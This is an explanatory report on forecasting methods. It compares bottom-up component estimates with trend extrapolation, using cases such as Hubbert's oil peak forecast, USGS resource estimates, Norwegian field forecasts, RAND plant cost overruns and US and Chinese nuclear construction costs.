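# Bottom-up engineering estimates and top-down trend models in resource and technology forecasting

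## What is the difference between a bottom-up estimate and a trend model?

Resource and technology forecasters estimate future quantities such as the oil a region will produce, the price of solar power or the number of transistors on a chip. Most forecasts in this report use one of two methods or a mixture of them. In a *bottom-up estimate*, the forecaster divides a system into components, estimates each one and combines the results. In a *trend model*, the forecaster fits a curve to past values of the total and extends it.

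Suppose a region produces 100,000 barrels of oil a day, and two forecasters estimate its output in ten years. The bottom-up forecaster lists the fields and adds up their expected output. Existing fields lose 5% of their output each year, which leaves about 60,000 barrels a day after a decade. New fields under construction should add 30,000, and the forecaster allows 5,000 for fields not yet discovered, for a total of 95,000. The trend modeller looks only at the region's total output, which has grown by 2% a year for a long time, and extends that growth to get about 122,000.

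The two forecasts differ by 27,000 barrels a day because the trend modeller assumes that companies will keep finding and developing oil at the old pace, without saying where, while the bottom-up forecaster counts the projects on the list, plus a guess. That count may miss projects that nobody has planned yet, and either forecast could be right.

### Inputs and assumptions

A bottom-up oil forecast needs each field's current output, the recoverable oil left and the rate of decline. New fields also need a start date and a plateau, the steady level of output a field holds before it declines. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, describes how modellers fill in these numbers. The consultancy EnergyFiles, for example, assumed that output would decline by 5% a year in onshore fields, 15% in offshore fields and 3% in regions without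 data, unless it had more specific information about a field. A world model by the analyst Miller raised the recoverable oil in each field by 0.2% a year to allow for better technology.

This work lets the forecaster get the shape of the total by adding up the parts instead of assuming it. Brandt's review describes an idealised offshore basin with about 40 fields. Companies find the largest fields first and bring each into production two or three years later. Each field's output stays briefly at a plateau and then declines. Total output follows a smooth bell curve. Real British output was more jagged because companies did not find the fields in order of size and because accidents interrupted production.

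The main weakness of bottom-up estimates is the number of assumptions they require. Even the best database misses small projects, spread over tens of thousands of sites, to extract more oil from old fields. Many of the databases are also private, so outsiders cannot check them. Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a consulting firm, argued that its field-by-field method cut uncertainty by an order of magnitude compared with curve fitting. Another firm, PFC Energy, also built its forecast from the bottom up but expected world oil production to peak much earlier. Jakobsson, Söderbergh and colleagues (2014) reviewed nine such models in *Bottom-up modeling of oil production*. They doubted that the detail made predictions more accurate, but valued it for showing where the uncertainty lies.

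A trend model needs far fewer inputs than a bottom-up estimate: a historical series, a type of curve and sometimes a limit from outside the series. For oil, the limit is usually the *ultimate recoverable resource*, which is all the oil an area will ever produce, including past production. The modeller then fits the curve to the data. The forecast depends on the large assumption that there will be no *structural break*, a change in the process behind the series that makes its past growth a poor guide to its future.

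In a trend model, the choice of curve matters as much as the data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing a suitable curve as the condition for success. In an older comparison, the statistician Wiorkowski fitted two functions to the same oil production record. They matched the past almost equally well but implied very different amounts of oil still to come, so the record alone was not enough to choose between them.

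In 1993 Hammond and Mackay fitted a curve to British oil production and projected output of between 15 and 70 million tonnes for the year 2000. Actual output was above 130 million. Their data included a slump that followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, and the curve continued the slump as though the oil were running out. Brandt argues that a field-level modeller could have recognised the cause and expected a recovery, because the reserves and most of the equipment were still there. This is plausible, but Brandt is judging in hindsight and does not compare the curve with a field-level forecast from 1993.

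### Exponential growth and two other curves

The simplest trend that forecasters commonly extend is constant exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. If output starts at P₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, then after t years it is

P(t) = P₀e^(rt).

The doubling time T is the value of t at which e^(rt) equals 2, so

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

At 7% a year, output doubles in 0.693 / 0.07 = 9.9 years, and in three decades it grows about eightfold.

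Growth of this kind can change a forecast drastically. In 1909 D. T. Day calculated, in work that included a report for Congress, that American oil would last 90 years at the current rate of production but only 25 if production kept growing. The two figures are consistent if production grows about 8.7% a year, doubling every eight years. Day combined a trend in production with a separate estimate of the available oil, and that estimate turned out to be the least accurate part. In the calculation, production also rises until the oil runs out and then stops abruptly, which does not happen in any oil region.

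Two other curves are common in this subject. The *logistic curve*, or S-curve, starts out almost exponential, but its percentage growth rate falls steadily to zero as it nears a ceiling. The *experience curve*, also called Wright's law, relates cost to accumulated production instead of to time. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost falls by a fixed percentage.

### The method and the person

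Real forecasts often mix the two methods. The forecast for the imaginary region above did so by applying a trend, a 5% annual decline, to fields instead of to the region. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, find the same mixing in forecasts of energy costs. An engineer can split the cost of a wind turbine into materials, equipment, installation and finance to calculate how much a cheaper component would save, but needs an experience curve or somebody's judgement to forecast how much cheaper the component will become. A trend model can also use bottom-up inputs. The geologist Colin Campbell used a field database to estimate each country's total oil, and then applied a simple rule under which production declines once half of the total is gone.

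Either method can also be used by an *insider*, meaning someone with detailed working knowledge of the system, or by an outsider. M. King Hubbert, whose curve for US oil production is the most famous trend model in the field, was a geophysicist at Shell. An outsider can build a component model from published data, and EnergyFiles assembled most of its database from public sources. Insiders can also use neither method. In an expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists, researchers often ask for the future cost of a whole technology, and the answer may come from a component model, a remembered trend or a hunch. If such a forecast fails, that is evidence against the experts' judgement, but it is evidence against bottom-up estimation only if they estimated the components.

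### The inside view and the outside view

Psychologists draw a related distinction. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. As he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, after a year of work he asked each member how long the rest would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, though minutes earlier his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

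Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the first approach the *inside view*, in which the forecaster looks at the plan and circumstances of the case at hand. The *outside view*, or reference class forecasting, starts from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that the inside view leads to optimism because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios and neglects the statistics of the past. The textbook project is weak evidence for this, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. A better argument is that a long project offers many chances for a mishap, even if any single one is unlikely, and the record of past projects already includes their mishaps.

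The distinction between inside and outside views only partly matches the one between bottom-up estimates and trend models. Kahneman's team reached its two-year estimate partly by extrapolating from the two chapters it had already written, which is a small trend model and also a clear case of the inside view. A curve fitted to one region's oil output is likewise a trend model based on the inside view, because it uses only that region's history. A bottom-up forecaster can also take an outside view of each component, for instance by assuming that a new offshore field will decline at the average rate of older ones.

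*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) compares two kinds of forecast for Norwegian oil fields. Companies made the first kind for 71 fields when they decided to invest, typically with detailed computer models of the rock and fluids. In their first five years, the fields produced roughly 20% less than forecast. Nesvold and Bratvold made the second, cruder kind from the production histories of 19 abandoned fields. They averaged the histories, giving more weight to fields of similar size, and stretched the result to fit the new field's expected lifetime and volume. On average, actual output almost equalled this forecast.

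The crude forecast takes the outside view, but it is not a trend model in the sense used here, because a new field has no past output to extend. It also took the field's total volume from the companies' own estimate at the time of the investment decision, so it improved only on their timing and their ranges.

### Forecasts, targets and conditional projections

A number about the future can be one of three things, and each needs a different test. A *forecast* is what its author expects to happen, and we test it against what does happen. A *target* is a value that someone wants or needs to reach, such as the almost 20 gigawatts of offshore wind that the British government aimed to install by 2020, which Gambhir and colleagues discuss. Missing a target is a failure of delivery, and it shows poor foresight only if the planners expected to succeed. Reaching a target does not prove foresight, because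 people work to make it happen.

A number's label does not always show which kind it is. Norwegian oil companies must report expected production to the government, but staff who want a project approved have a reason to overestimate. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, found that forecasts were more optimistic in the years after low oil prices, when a project needs more oil to look profitable. They suspect the forecasts were deliberately inflated, though the correlation is only suggestive.

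A *conditional projection* is a claim about what will happen under a given condition, such as a particular oil price, policy or level of research funding. In 1953 Eugene Ayres projected that US oil production would peak in 1960 if the country's ultimate recoverable resource was 100 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production did peak in 1970, but both resource figures were too low. Brandt notes that by 2009 the country had already produced more than 200 billion barrels and had significant reserves left.

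Scoring a conditional projection fairly therefore means first checking whether its condition held. If it didn't, a scorer can rerun the model with the true value to see whether the error came from the input or the model. Few people seem to do this. Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum compared oil models under identical assumptions in reports from 1982 and 1992, and Brandt found no later study of how accurate those models had been.

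### How to score a forecast

The basic measure is *error*, the difference between the forecast and the outcome, often given as a percentage of the outcome. Even the top of Hammond and Mackay's range, 70 million tonnes, was at least 46% below the outcome of more than 130 million. *Bias* is the average error with the signs kept. A forecaster who is 20% too high one year and 20% too low the next makes large errors but has no bias. Bias matters because it is the part of the error that a user can correct in advance.

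Many forecasters give a range as well as a central figure, and *coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If the ranges are meant to hold the outcome 80% of the time, coverage should be about 80%. Bratvold and colleagues checked this for the first four years of output from 32 Norwegian fields. Only 10 of the outcomes, or 31%, fell inside the range, which shows overconfidence, and 27 of the 32 fields produced less than the central forecast, which shows optimism. Some of the overconfidence may be due to early government guidelines, which did not say what probability the low and high figures should represent. In the larger sample that Nesvold and Bratvold used, about half the outcomes fell inside the range after four years, which is better but still far below 80%.

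Coverage alone is easy to cheat, since a forecaster can make every range enormous. Statisticians therefore use *scoring rules* that penalise both distance from the outcome and needless width. A *proper* scoring rule is one under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they really believe. Nesvold and Bratvold turned such a score, in which lower is better and zero is perfect, into a measure of skill:

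skill = (reference score − forecast score) / (reference score − perfect score).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the reference scores 0. Measured against the crude forecast from abandoned fields, the companies' own forecasts scored below zero in every year examined.

Outcomes can take decades to arrive, so researchers also run *hindcasts*, in which they give a method only the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Tsai and colleagues limited their review of trend extrapolation to papers that tested forecasts on held-back data and met several other criteria, and only 25 of the 327 papers they read in full qualified. A close fit to past data is no substitute for such a test. A 1990 simulation of US oil by Davidsen and colleagues reproduced historical demand very well but also projected substantial synthetic fuel production by 2000,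 which never happened.

Trend models are easier to hindcast than bottom-up estimates. A researcher can fit a trend model to data up to 1990, for example, and compare its forecast with the later data. Hindcasting a bottom-up estimate requires the researcher to reconstruct what people knew in 1990 about every field or machine, and to keep later knowledge out of the many judgements involved.

How researchers choose the test data also matters. Nesvold and Bratvold tried correcting the companies' forecasts with factors learned from other fields. When they picked the test fields at random, so that the training and test sets both included old and new fields, the correction removed the optimism completely. They also learned the factors from fields that started up between 1995 and 2013 and applied them to later ones, as a forecaster in 2013 would have had to do, and the corrected forecasts were still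 too high.

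## When does adding up the parts give a better forecast, and when a worse one?

Adding up components works best when the forecaster's mistakes about them are unrelated, because overestimates then offset underestimates. The benefit shrinks quickly if the same mistake affects many components, and offsetting doesn't correct for components the forecaster left out.

### The error of a sum

Suppose a forecast is the sum of n components, each of size m. The forecaster's error on each has a standard deviation, or typical size, of s, expressed as a share of m. Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two components. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total error contains one term for each component and one for each ordered pair of components:

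variance = n s²m² + n(n − 1) r s²m².

Taking the square root and dividing by the total, nm, gives

relative error of the total = s √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

If estimates for 25 oil fields of equal size each have an error of 40%, and the errors are independent, the error of the total is 40% × √(1/25), or 8%. If the correlation r between each pair of errors is 0.3, the error of the total rises to 40% × √(8.2/25), or about 23%.

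When errors are correlated, more detail helps very little. With 100 fields and a 40% error on each, the error of the total would be 4% if the errors were independent, but it is 22% if their correlation is 0.3. Adding more fields cannot bring it below s√r, or 21.9% here, where s is the error on each field and r is the correlation. More detail may also raise s, because small components are often harder to estimate than large ones.

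Errors are correlated when components share an assumption. If offshore fields decline by 18% a year instead of the 15% that EnergyFiles assumed, the forecast for every one of them is too high. Adding up the components does not reduce a percentage error that is the same in all of them, so if each is 20% too low, the total is also 20% too low.

The formula also assumes components of equal size. If one field supplies half of a region's output and its forecast has a 40% error, that field alone contributes a 20% error to the total.

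### Missing components

If the true total is 100 and the forecaster's list covers items worth only 80, the forecast will be 20 units too low on average. If the list has 25 equal-sized items with independent errors of 40%, their sum will typically be off by another 8%, or 6.4 units, in either direction. Estimating all 25 perfectly would remove that second error, but the forecast would still be 20 units too low.

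An allowance for missing items can improve a bottom-up estimate, but forecasters can't work out its size from the list itself, so they usually base it on past discovery rates or judgement. A trend model includes such items automatically, as long as they keep appearing at the same rate as before.

### When one equation beats many

Even with a complete list of components, a single equation for the total can forecast better than the sum of separate equations. This happens because forecasters have to estimate their equations from limited data and often leave out something important. If they knew exactly what process generated each component, the best forecast of the total would be the weighted sum of the best component forecasts, according to *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a paper on euro-area forecasting.

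In 1960 the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* that forecasting the total directly can avoid the errors caused by such omissions. For example, two oil companies might watch each other and each set its drilling budget at half of their combined profits. Total drilling spending then equals total profits. If the companies' profits vary independently, an analyst who relates each company's budget only to its own profits will find that it spends half of any increase. When company A earns an extra $10 million, the analyst predicts $5 million more drilling by A and none by B, but both companies spend $5 million more. An equation relating total drilling spending to total profits correctly predicts the $10 million increase, even if the analyst doesn't know that the companies watch each other.

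This advantage disappears if the component equations are correct, the components respond differently and their mix changes. Suppose instead that A spends 80% of its profits on drilling and B spends 20%. If $10 million of profit moves from B to A, total profits stay the same and the aggregate equation predicts no change, but drilling spending actually rises by $6 million because A spends $8 million more and B $2 million less. The aggregate equation would be reliable only if both companies spent the same share or their profits always moved in proportion.

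Grunfeld and Griliches were arguing against their field's usual belief in disaggregation, which Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, recalls Robert Solow calling "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession". They chose between the methods by comparing how well each predicted the total within the historical data. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended this criterion to component equations whose errors are correlated. That correlation matters for the same reason as r in the formula above.

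Errors in the data can also explain a good fit for the total. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, found a similar pattern in research spending by American manufacturers. Random mistakes in individual firms' figures can obscure the relation at firm level but partly cancel in industry averages. The firm-level equation may then be correctly specified, and better data would restore its advantage.

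### Experiments on judgement

Many bottom-up estimates rest on judgement instead of fitted equations. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested whether people judge better when a question is broken into parts. They gave 151 students at the Wharton School either a direct question or a version broken into parts. For example, some students estimated directly how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was colour, and the researchers combined these answers arithmetically.

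They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a score of 2 means the estimate was either twice or half the true value. There were 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The median score was better with decomposition in 11 of them, equal in one and slightly worse in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant.

Decomposition helped most on the questions students knew least about. In one group, the median answer for the number of American families was wrong by a factor of 1.3 whether the question was asked directly or decomposed. For the number of postcards that pupils had sent to a Philadelphia radio contest, decomposition reduced the error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful.

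Most of these breakdowns multiply factors instead of adding components, so the averaging formula does not apply. When k factors have small, independent relative errors of size s, their product has a relative error of about s√k. Four factors that are each 20% off give an answer that is about 40% off. Multiplying therefore helps only when people know the factors much better than they know the answer.

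MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies and found that breaking a problem into parts made estimates more accurate on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In their own experiments, with 280 people and 1,078 estimates, this again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities.

The quality of the breakdown may matter too. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the 1975 versions without knowing the answers. In a small side test, 11 students who wrote their own breakdowns did worse than 11 who were given one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

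*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) reports a more realistic test at the Norwegian branch of an IT consultancy. Seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers, read the specifications of two real projects that had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project bottom-up, by adding up estimates for its activities, and the other top-down, by judging the project as a whole. These top-down estimates are not trend models, because they do not extrapolate from a series of past data.

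The bottom-up estimates were off by an average of 23% for the larger project and 31% for the smaller one, compared with 45% and 55% for the top-down estimates. But two of the seven top-down estimates came from teams that remembered similar projects and how long those had taken, and both were 12% off. The other five were off by an average of 67%. Two of those five teams had also remembered a similar project but could not recall how many hours it had taken. The company kept a database of past projects, but it was hard to search and no team found a match in it.

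The samples are tiny, and Jørgensen did not test the differences for statistical significance. The teams were also more used to working bottom-up, and had about 90 minutes for bottom-up estimates compared with 60 for top-down ones. More importantly, Jørgensen chose projects in which the finished product closely matched the specification. That made the comparison cleaner but removed the main danger for a bottom-up estimate, which is missing work that nobody has listed.

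The teams were just as overconfident when they estimated bottom-up as when they estimated top-down. On average they gave their ranges an 86% chance of containing the true figure, but only 43% of the ranges did.

### First-of-a-kind plants

Unlisted work was common in the chemical, oil and minerals plants that RAND, an American research institute, studied for the Department of Energy. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data from 34 firms. They analyzed 106 cost estimates for 40 North American plants, most of which used some technology new to commercial production. They sorted the estimates into five classes, from rough figures made during research to detailed ones based on nearly complete engineering.

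| Class of estimate | Range of accuracy the industry expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (research stage) | ±40% | 49% | 7 |
| 1 | ±30% | 62% | 18 |
| 2 | ±20% | 78% | 30 |
| 3 | ±10% | 83% | 27 |
| 4 (detailed engineering) | ±5% | 93% | 24 |

A typical plant cost about twice its earliest estimate, although the industry assumed that its errors were small and as likely to be high as low. Merrow and colleagues had already removed from these figures the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes of plan, which firms often blame for such overruns. Together such outside causes made up only about a quarter of the average total shortfall.

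Most of the rest came from incomplete information. An early estimator cannot price equipment that is not yet in the design. Engineers may later find that the process needs an extra step to remove impurities, or a more expensive alloy to withstand the pressure. These are the missing components of the earlier example, and they nearly always raise the cost. Merrow and colleagues warn that a careful estimate of a poorly understood plant is no more reliable than a quick one, but that managers may trust it more.

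They then tried to predict how far each estimate would fall short. Their regression equation gives the expected ratio of estimated to final cost, with coefficients rounded here:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011C + 0.0011D − kP.

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that is for technology unproven in commercial use. I is a rating of problems with impurities, from 0 to 5, and C is the number of linked process steps. D is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate includes. P ranges from 2 for a thoroughly defined project to 8 for one with no site and no engineering. The coefficient of P, k, is 0.040 for a process already demonstrated on a large scale and 0.064 for one still in development.

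For example, the equation gives a ratio of about 0.50 for a six-step plant still in development, with half of its cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 3, one of the three minor items included and a definition score of 6. That plant should cost about twice its bottom-up estimate. A plant with the same number of steps and the same minor items, but with proven technology, no impurity problems and a definition score of 2, gets a ratio of about 1.01, so its bottom-up estimate should be close to the actual cost.

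The equation explained 83% of the variation in the ratio and came within 10 percentage points for 88 of the 106 estimates. These figures probably overstate the equation's accuracy, because Merrow and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to fit it, after trying many alternatives, and several estimates often came from the same plant. Firms also rated their impurity problems after the fact, when they knew how much trouble these had caused. The researchers advised firms to refit the equation to their own past projects before relying on it.

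Output forecasts were also too optimistic. Planners usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with data ran below 85% in the second half of their first year. Low output compounds an error in the construction cost estimate because these plants are expensive to build, and one that runs at half capacity has nearly twice the capital cost per unit of output.

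### Nuclear plants and repeated construction

American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as more were built. Engineers usually expect later copies of a plant to be cheaper, even though the cost of the first may be hard to estimate. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied the construction costs of 107 US plants, excluding interest. Costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, whereas published guidelines and scenarios assumed they would fall by between 1% and 10%.

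This average could have hidden savings within individual designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that had passed 8 gigawatts of installed capacity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same standard design differed in some details, which may explain part of the increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for the causes by splitting the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and tracking each one from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. Labour productivity also fell. At two recent projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

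A wrong assumption about labour productivity affects the cost estimate for every structure on the site, so the errors are strongly correlated and adding more accounts does little to reduce them. The component model was still useful for identifying afterwards which costs had risen. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase in the cost of the reactor's containment building between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference from safety requirements. These requirements may also have contributed indirectly, for example by prompting design changes and extra paperwork.

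The failed forecasts combined bottom-up estimates with an assumption about the trend. Engineers estimated the cost of a plant from its components, then often assumed that costs would decline at some rate for later plants. Costs rose instead. A trend model fitted to actual American costs would have predicted an increase, though Eash-Gates and colleagues did not test such a model on past data.

Such a model would have failed in China. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Liu and colleagues credit China's domestic supply chains, stable regulation and steady state support. They compiled the Chinese figures from public sources, and Eash-Gates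 and colleagues caution that independently verified costs from China are scarce. Still, the contrast suggests that nuclear costs do not inevitably rise.

Forecasters still expect American reactor costs to fall. Power Magazine reports a study that estimates $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt for the next two reactors of Vogtle's design, the AP1000, with the cost of later ones falling towards $4,625. Eash-Gates and colleagues gave about $11,000 for Vogtle while it was still under construction. Repetition made solar panels and batteries cheaper, but factories repeat the same steps far more often, and under steadier conditions, than builders do on a construction site.

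### Correcting an estimate with past cases

A forecaster can also correct a bottom-up estimate by finding how far similar past projects departed from their own estimates and adjusting the new one accordingly. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg helped bring this method, called reference class forecasting, into British transport budgeting in 2004.

Suppose a firm has a Class 1 estimate of $100 million for a new plant. In the RAND figures, estimates in this class averaged 62% of the final cost, so the corrected figure is 100 / 0.62, or about $161 million. One standard deviation either side of that average was 40% to 85%, which gives a range of roughly $118 million to $250 million. This correction can allow for problems and missing components that the firm hasn't identified.

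Critics object that the result depends on the choice of class. If the two six-step plants described earlier were each estimated at $100 million, the new one would cost about $200 million and the conventional one about $99 million. Putting both in one class would make the conventional plant's budget too high and the new plant's too low. Narrower classes reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, and for a really new technology there may be none. The RAND equation is one compromise, because it is fitted to all the plants together but adjusts for their differences. Reactors pose the same problem, since American and Chinese records would lead to very different corrections.

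Peter Love, a construction researcher, and other critics also question the overruns used to set the corrections. If analysts start from an early budget, they may count a later decision to build something bigger as a forecasting error. This concern is fair, but changes of plan affected only 9 of RAND's 106 estimates. After Merrow and colleagues adjusted for these changes and removed the other outside causes, the average estimate was still only 78% of the final cost. The same may not be true of railways or roads, where changes of plan may be more common.

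Corrections can also go out of date, as Nesvold and Bratvold's did for the newer Norwegian oil fields. Estimators may start correcting for the error themselves. Merrow and colleagues reported that some firms had already begun adding allowances based on the RAND results, so a reviewer who applied the equation to one of those firms' estimates would correct the same error twice. To avoid this, the reviewer needs to know how the estimator arrived at every allowance in the original figure.

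## Did Hubbert's curve predict US oil production better than the geologists did?

Hubbert predicted the 1970 peak in US oil production much better than the US Geological Survey (USGS) did, and production then declined for 38 years. But he underestimated how much oil the country would eventually produce, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 peak. The dispute is also a poor test of trend models against bottom-up estimates, because both sides combined the two.

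### The 1956 forecast

*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) started from two facts about any resource of fixed size. Production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of annual production equals the total amount ever produced. A forecaster who knows that total can subtract past production to find the area under the future part of the curve.

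Hubbert took his estimate of the ultimate recoverable resource mostly from geologists. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had studied the world's sedimentary basins, the regions of layered rock where oil occurs, and estimated that American land would yield 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved. Estimates for the waters off Texas, Louisiana and California came to 17 billion, which he rounded up to 20 billion, for a total of 150 billion barrels. As a check, he took Wallace Pratt's estimate of 170 billion barrels for all petroleum liquids, removed the share that was not crude oil and got 144 billion.

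The country had already produced 52.5 billion barrels of an estimated total of 150 billion, so 97.5 billion remained. Hubbert drew the future curve by hand on a grid in which each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. The area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production had already filled about two. Output was still rising, but a late peak would leave too little oil for the long decline as old fields ran down. He concluded that production had to peak in about 1965. When he raised the total by 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

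Hubbert's 1956 forecast was a hybrid that took its total from geologists' basin studies, its starting point and slope from past production, and its shape from Hubbert's own judgement. Many later accounts describe it as a bell curve fitted to past production. Richard Duncan corrected them in a letter to the Oil and Gas Journal, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, which pointed out that the curve is not symmetrical.

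Hubbert chose to draw a single peak for the United States, although he wrote in the same paper that production of a finite resource could pass through several. He described Illinois, where output peaked around 1910 and then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring there with the seismograph, which let them find oil beneath the thick glacial deposits covering the state, and in 1940 output reached a second, much higher peak. A single peak is more plausible for a large area with many fields. According to another article in the Oil and Gas Journal, *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve*, companies had explored the many basins of the lower 48 states in one continuous cycle.

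### The logistic method

By 1962 Hubbert had a way to estimate the total from the industry's own statistics. He assumed that cumulative production follows a logistic curve. Let Q be the oil produced so far, U the ultimate recoverable resource and r the growth rate at the very start. Annual production P is then

P = rQ(1 − Q/U).

The term in brackets makes the percentage growth of Q fall to zero as Q approaches U, the curve's ceiling. Production is highest when half the oil is gone, and at that point

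P = rU/4.

If r is 6% a year and U is 200 billion barrels, production peaks at 0.06 × 200 / 4, or 3 billion barrels a year, when the country has produced 100 billion barrels, and then falls as quickly as it rose.

Dividing the first equation by Q gives a straight line:

P/Q = r − (r/U)Q.

The forecaster divides each year's production by cumulative production, Q, and plots the result against Q. In the example, this share is 4.5% when Q is 50 billion barrels and 3.75% when Q is 75 billion. It drops by 0.75 percentage points for every 25 billion barrels, so the line reaches zero after another 125 billion, at the correct total of 200 billion.

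In 1962 Hubbert used a different straight line from the same curve,

ln(U/Q − 1) = ln a − rt,

where t is time and a is a constant that sets the date of the peak. He tried various values of U and judged by eye which one fitted best. Using data from 1911 to 1961, he settled on 170 billion barrels, which put the peak at about 1967. He allowed that the total might be as high as 225 billion, with a peak in 1973.

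### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Suppose two countries both start with 6% growth, but one will eventually produce 200 billion barrels and the other 400 billion. When each has produced 10 billion, the first produces 570 million barrels a year and the second 585 million. A mild recession would change output by more than that 3% difference. The difference is obvious by the time each has produced 100 billion barrels, when the first produces 3 billion a year and the second 4.5 billion, but the first country is then already at its peak.

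American data still left the ceiling very uncertain in 1961. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil and Gas Journal, 2005), the physicist Alfred Cavallo refitted Hubbert's curve using ceilings from 150 billion to 600 billion barrels. He measured the fit by r², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. Every ceiling gave an r² between 0.9946 and 0.9991, so the fit gave little reason to prefer one over another.

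The best fit was 150 billion barrels with a peak in 1964. But American wells were then producing 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million, so a shortage of oil within three years was hard to believe. Hubbert also reviewed 14 estimates made by others between 1956 and 1961. Seven were between 145 billion and 200 billion barrels, and the rest ranged up to about 600 billion. His choice of 170 billion agreed with the lower half, so other people's estimates still supported the forecast even after he had a formula.

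The ceiling affects the height of the peak much more than its date. If two logistic curves have the same early growth, the one with twice the ceiling peaks one doubling time later, which is 11.6 years at 6% growth and 35 years at 2%. Cavallo calculated that a ceiling of 350 billion barrels, about twice Hubbert's figure, would have delayed the peak by 12 years, to 1982. Rapid early growth therefore allowed Hubbert to be badly wrong about the total and still get the date roughly right.

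### The Geological Survey's estimates

The USGS started from the rock that companies had not yet explored. Zapp (1962), in *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States*, used an earlier estimate that 1.86 million square miles of the country and its continental shelves were promising for oil. Exploring all of it with one well per two square miles, at an average depth of 6,000 feet, would require more than 5 billion feet of drilling. By the end of 1958, companies had drilled about 0.98 billion feet, less than a fifth of that.

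Zapp thought that this drilling had found roughly 120 billion barrels. The figure included 60 billion already produced, 30 billion in official reserves and another 30 billion for reserve growth, the tendency of estimates for known fields to rise. If the remaining rock yielded as much oil per foot drilled, the total would be

120 × 5 / 0.98 ≈ 610 billion barrels.

Sterman, Richardson and Davidsen (1987), in *Modeling the Estimation of Petroleum Resources in the United States*, give the Survey's projection by this method as 590 billion barrels. Zapp was more cautious in the 1962 bulletin. He wrote that nobody could yet predict the total reliably, but concluded that the supply of undiscovered oil would not limit production for at least 10 to 20 years.

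Hubbert had taken the ceiling for his curve from geologists, but Zapp, the Survey's geologist, forecast production with a trend model. American producing capacity, the most that wells could produce under good engineering practice, had risen from about 4.7 million barrels a day near the end of the Second World War to 9.9 million at the start of 1957. Zapp considered this growth the most realistic basis for prediction, and expected a similar increase over the next 10 to 20 years if demand justified enough drilling. He also noted that capacity was already 3.6 billion barrels a year, far above the peak that Hubbert had forecast for 1965.

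The Survey's 590 billion figure depended heavily on a weak assumption, that yield would stay constant. Companies drill the most promising places first, so later drilling usually finds less. Sterman and colleagues quote figures from *Science* in which discoveries fell from 276 barrels per foot of exploratory drilling in the late 1930s to about 35 by 1965. If the remaining 4 billion feet yielded 35 barrels each, they would add 140 billion barrels, for a total of about 260 billion instead of 610 billion. This calculation is rough, since the yield might have kept falling and early figures for new fields tend to be too low.

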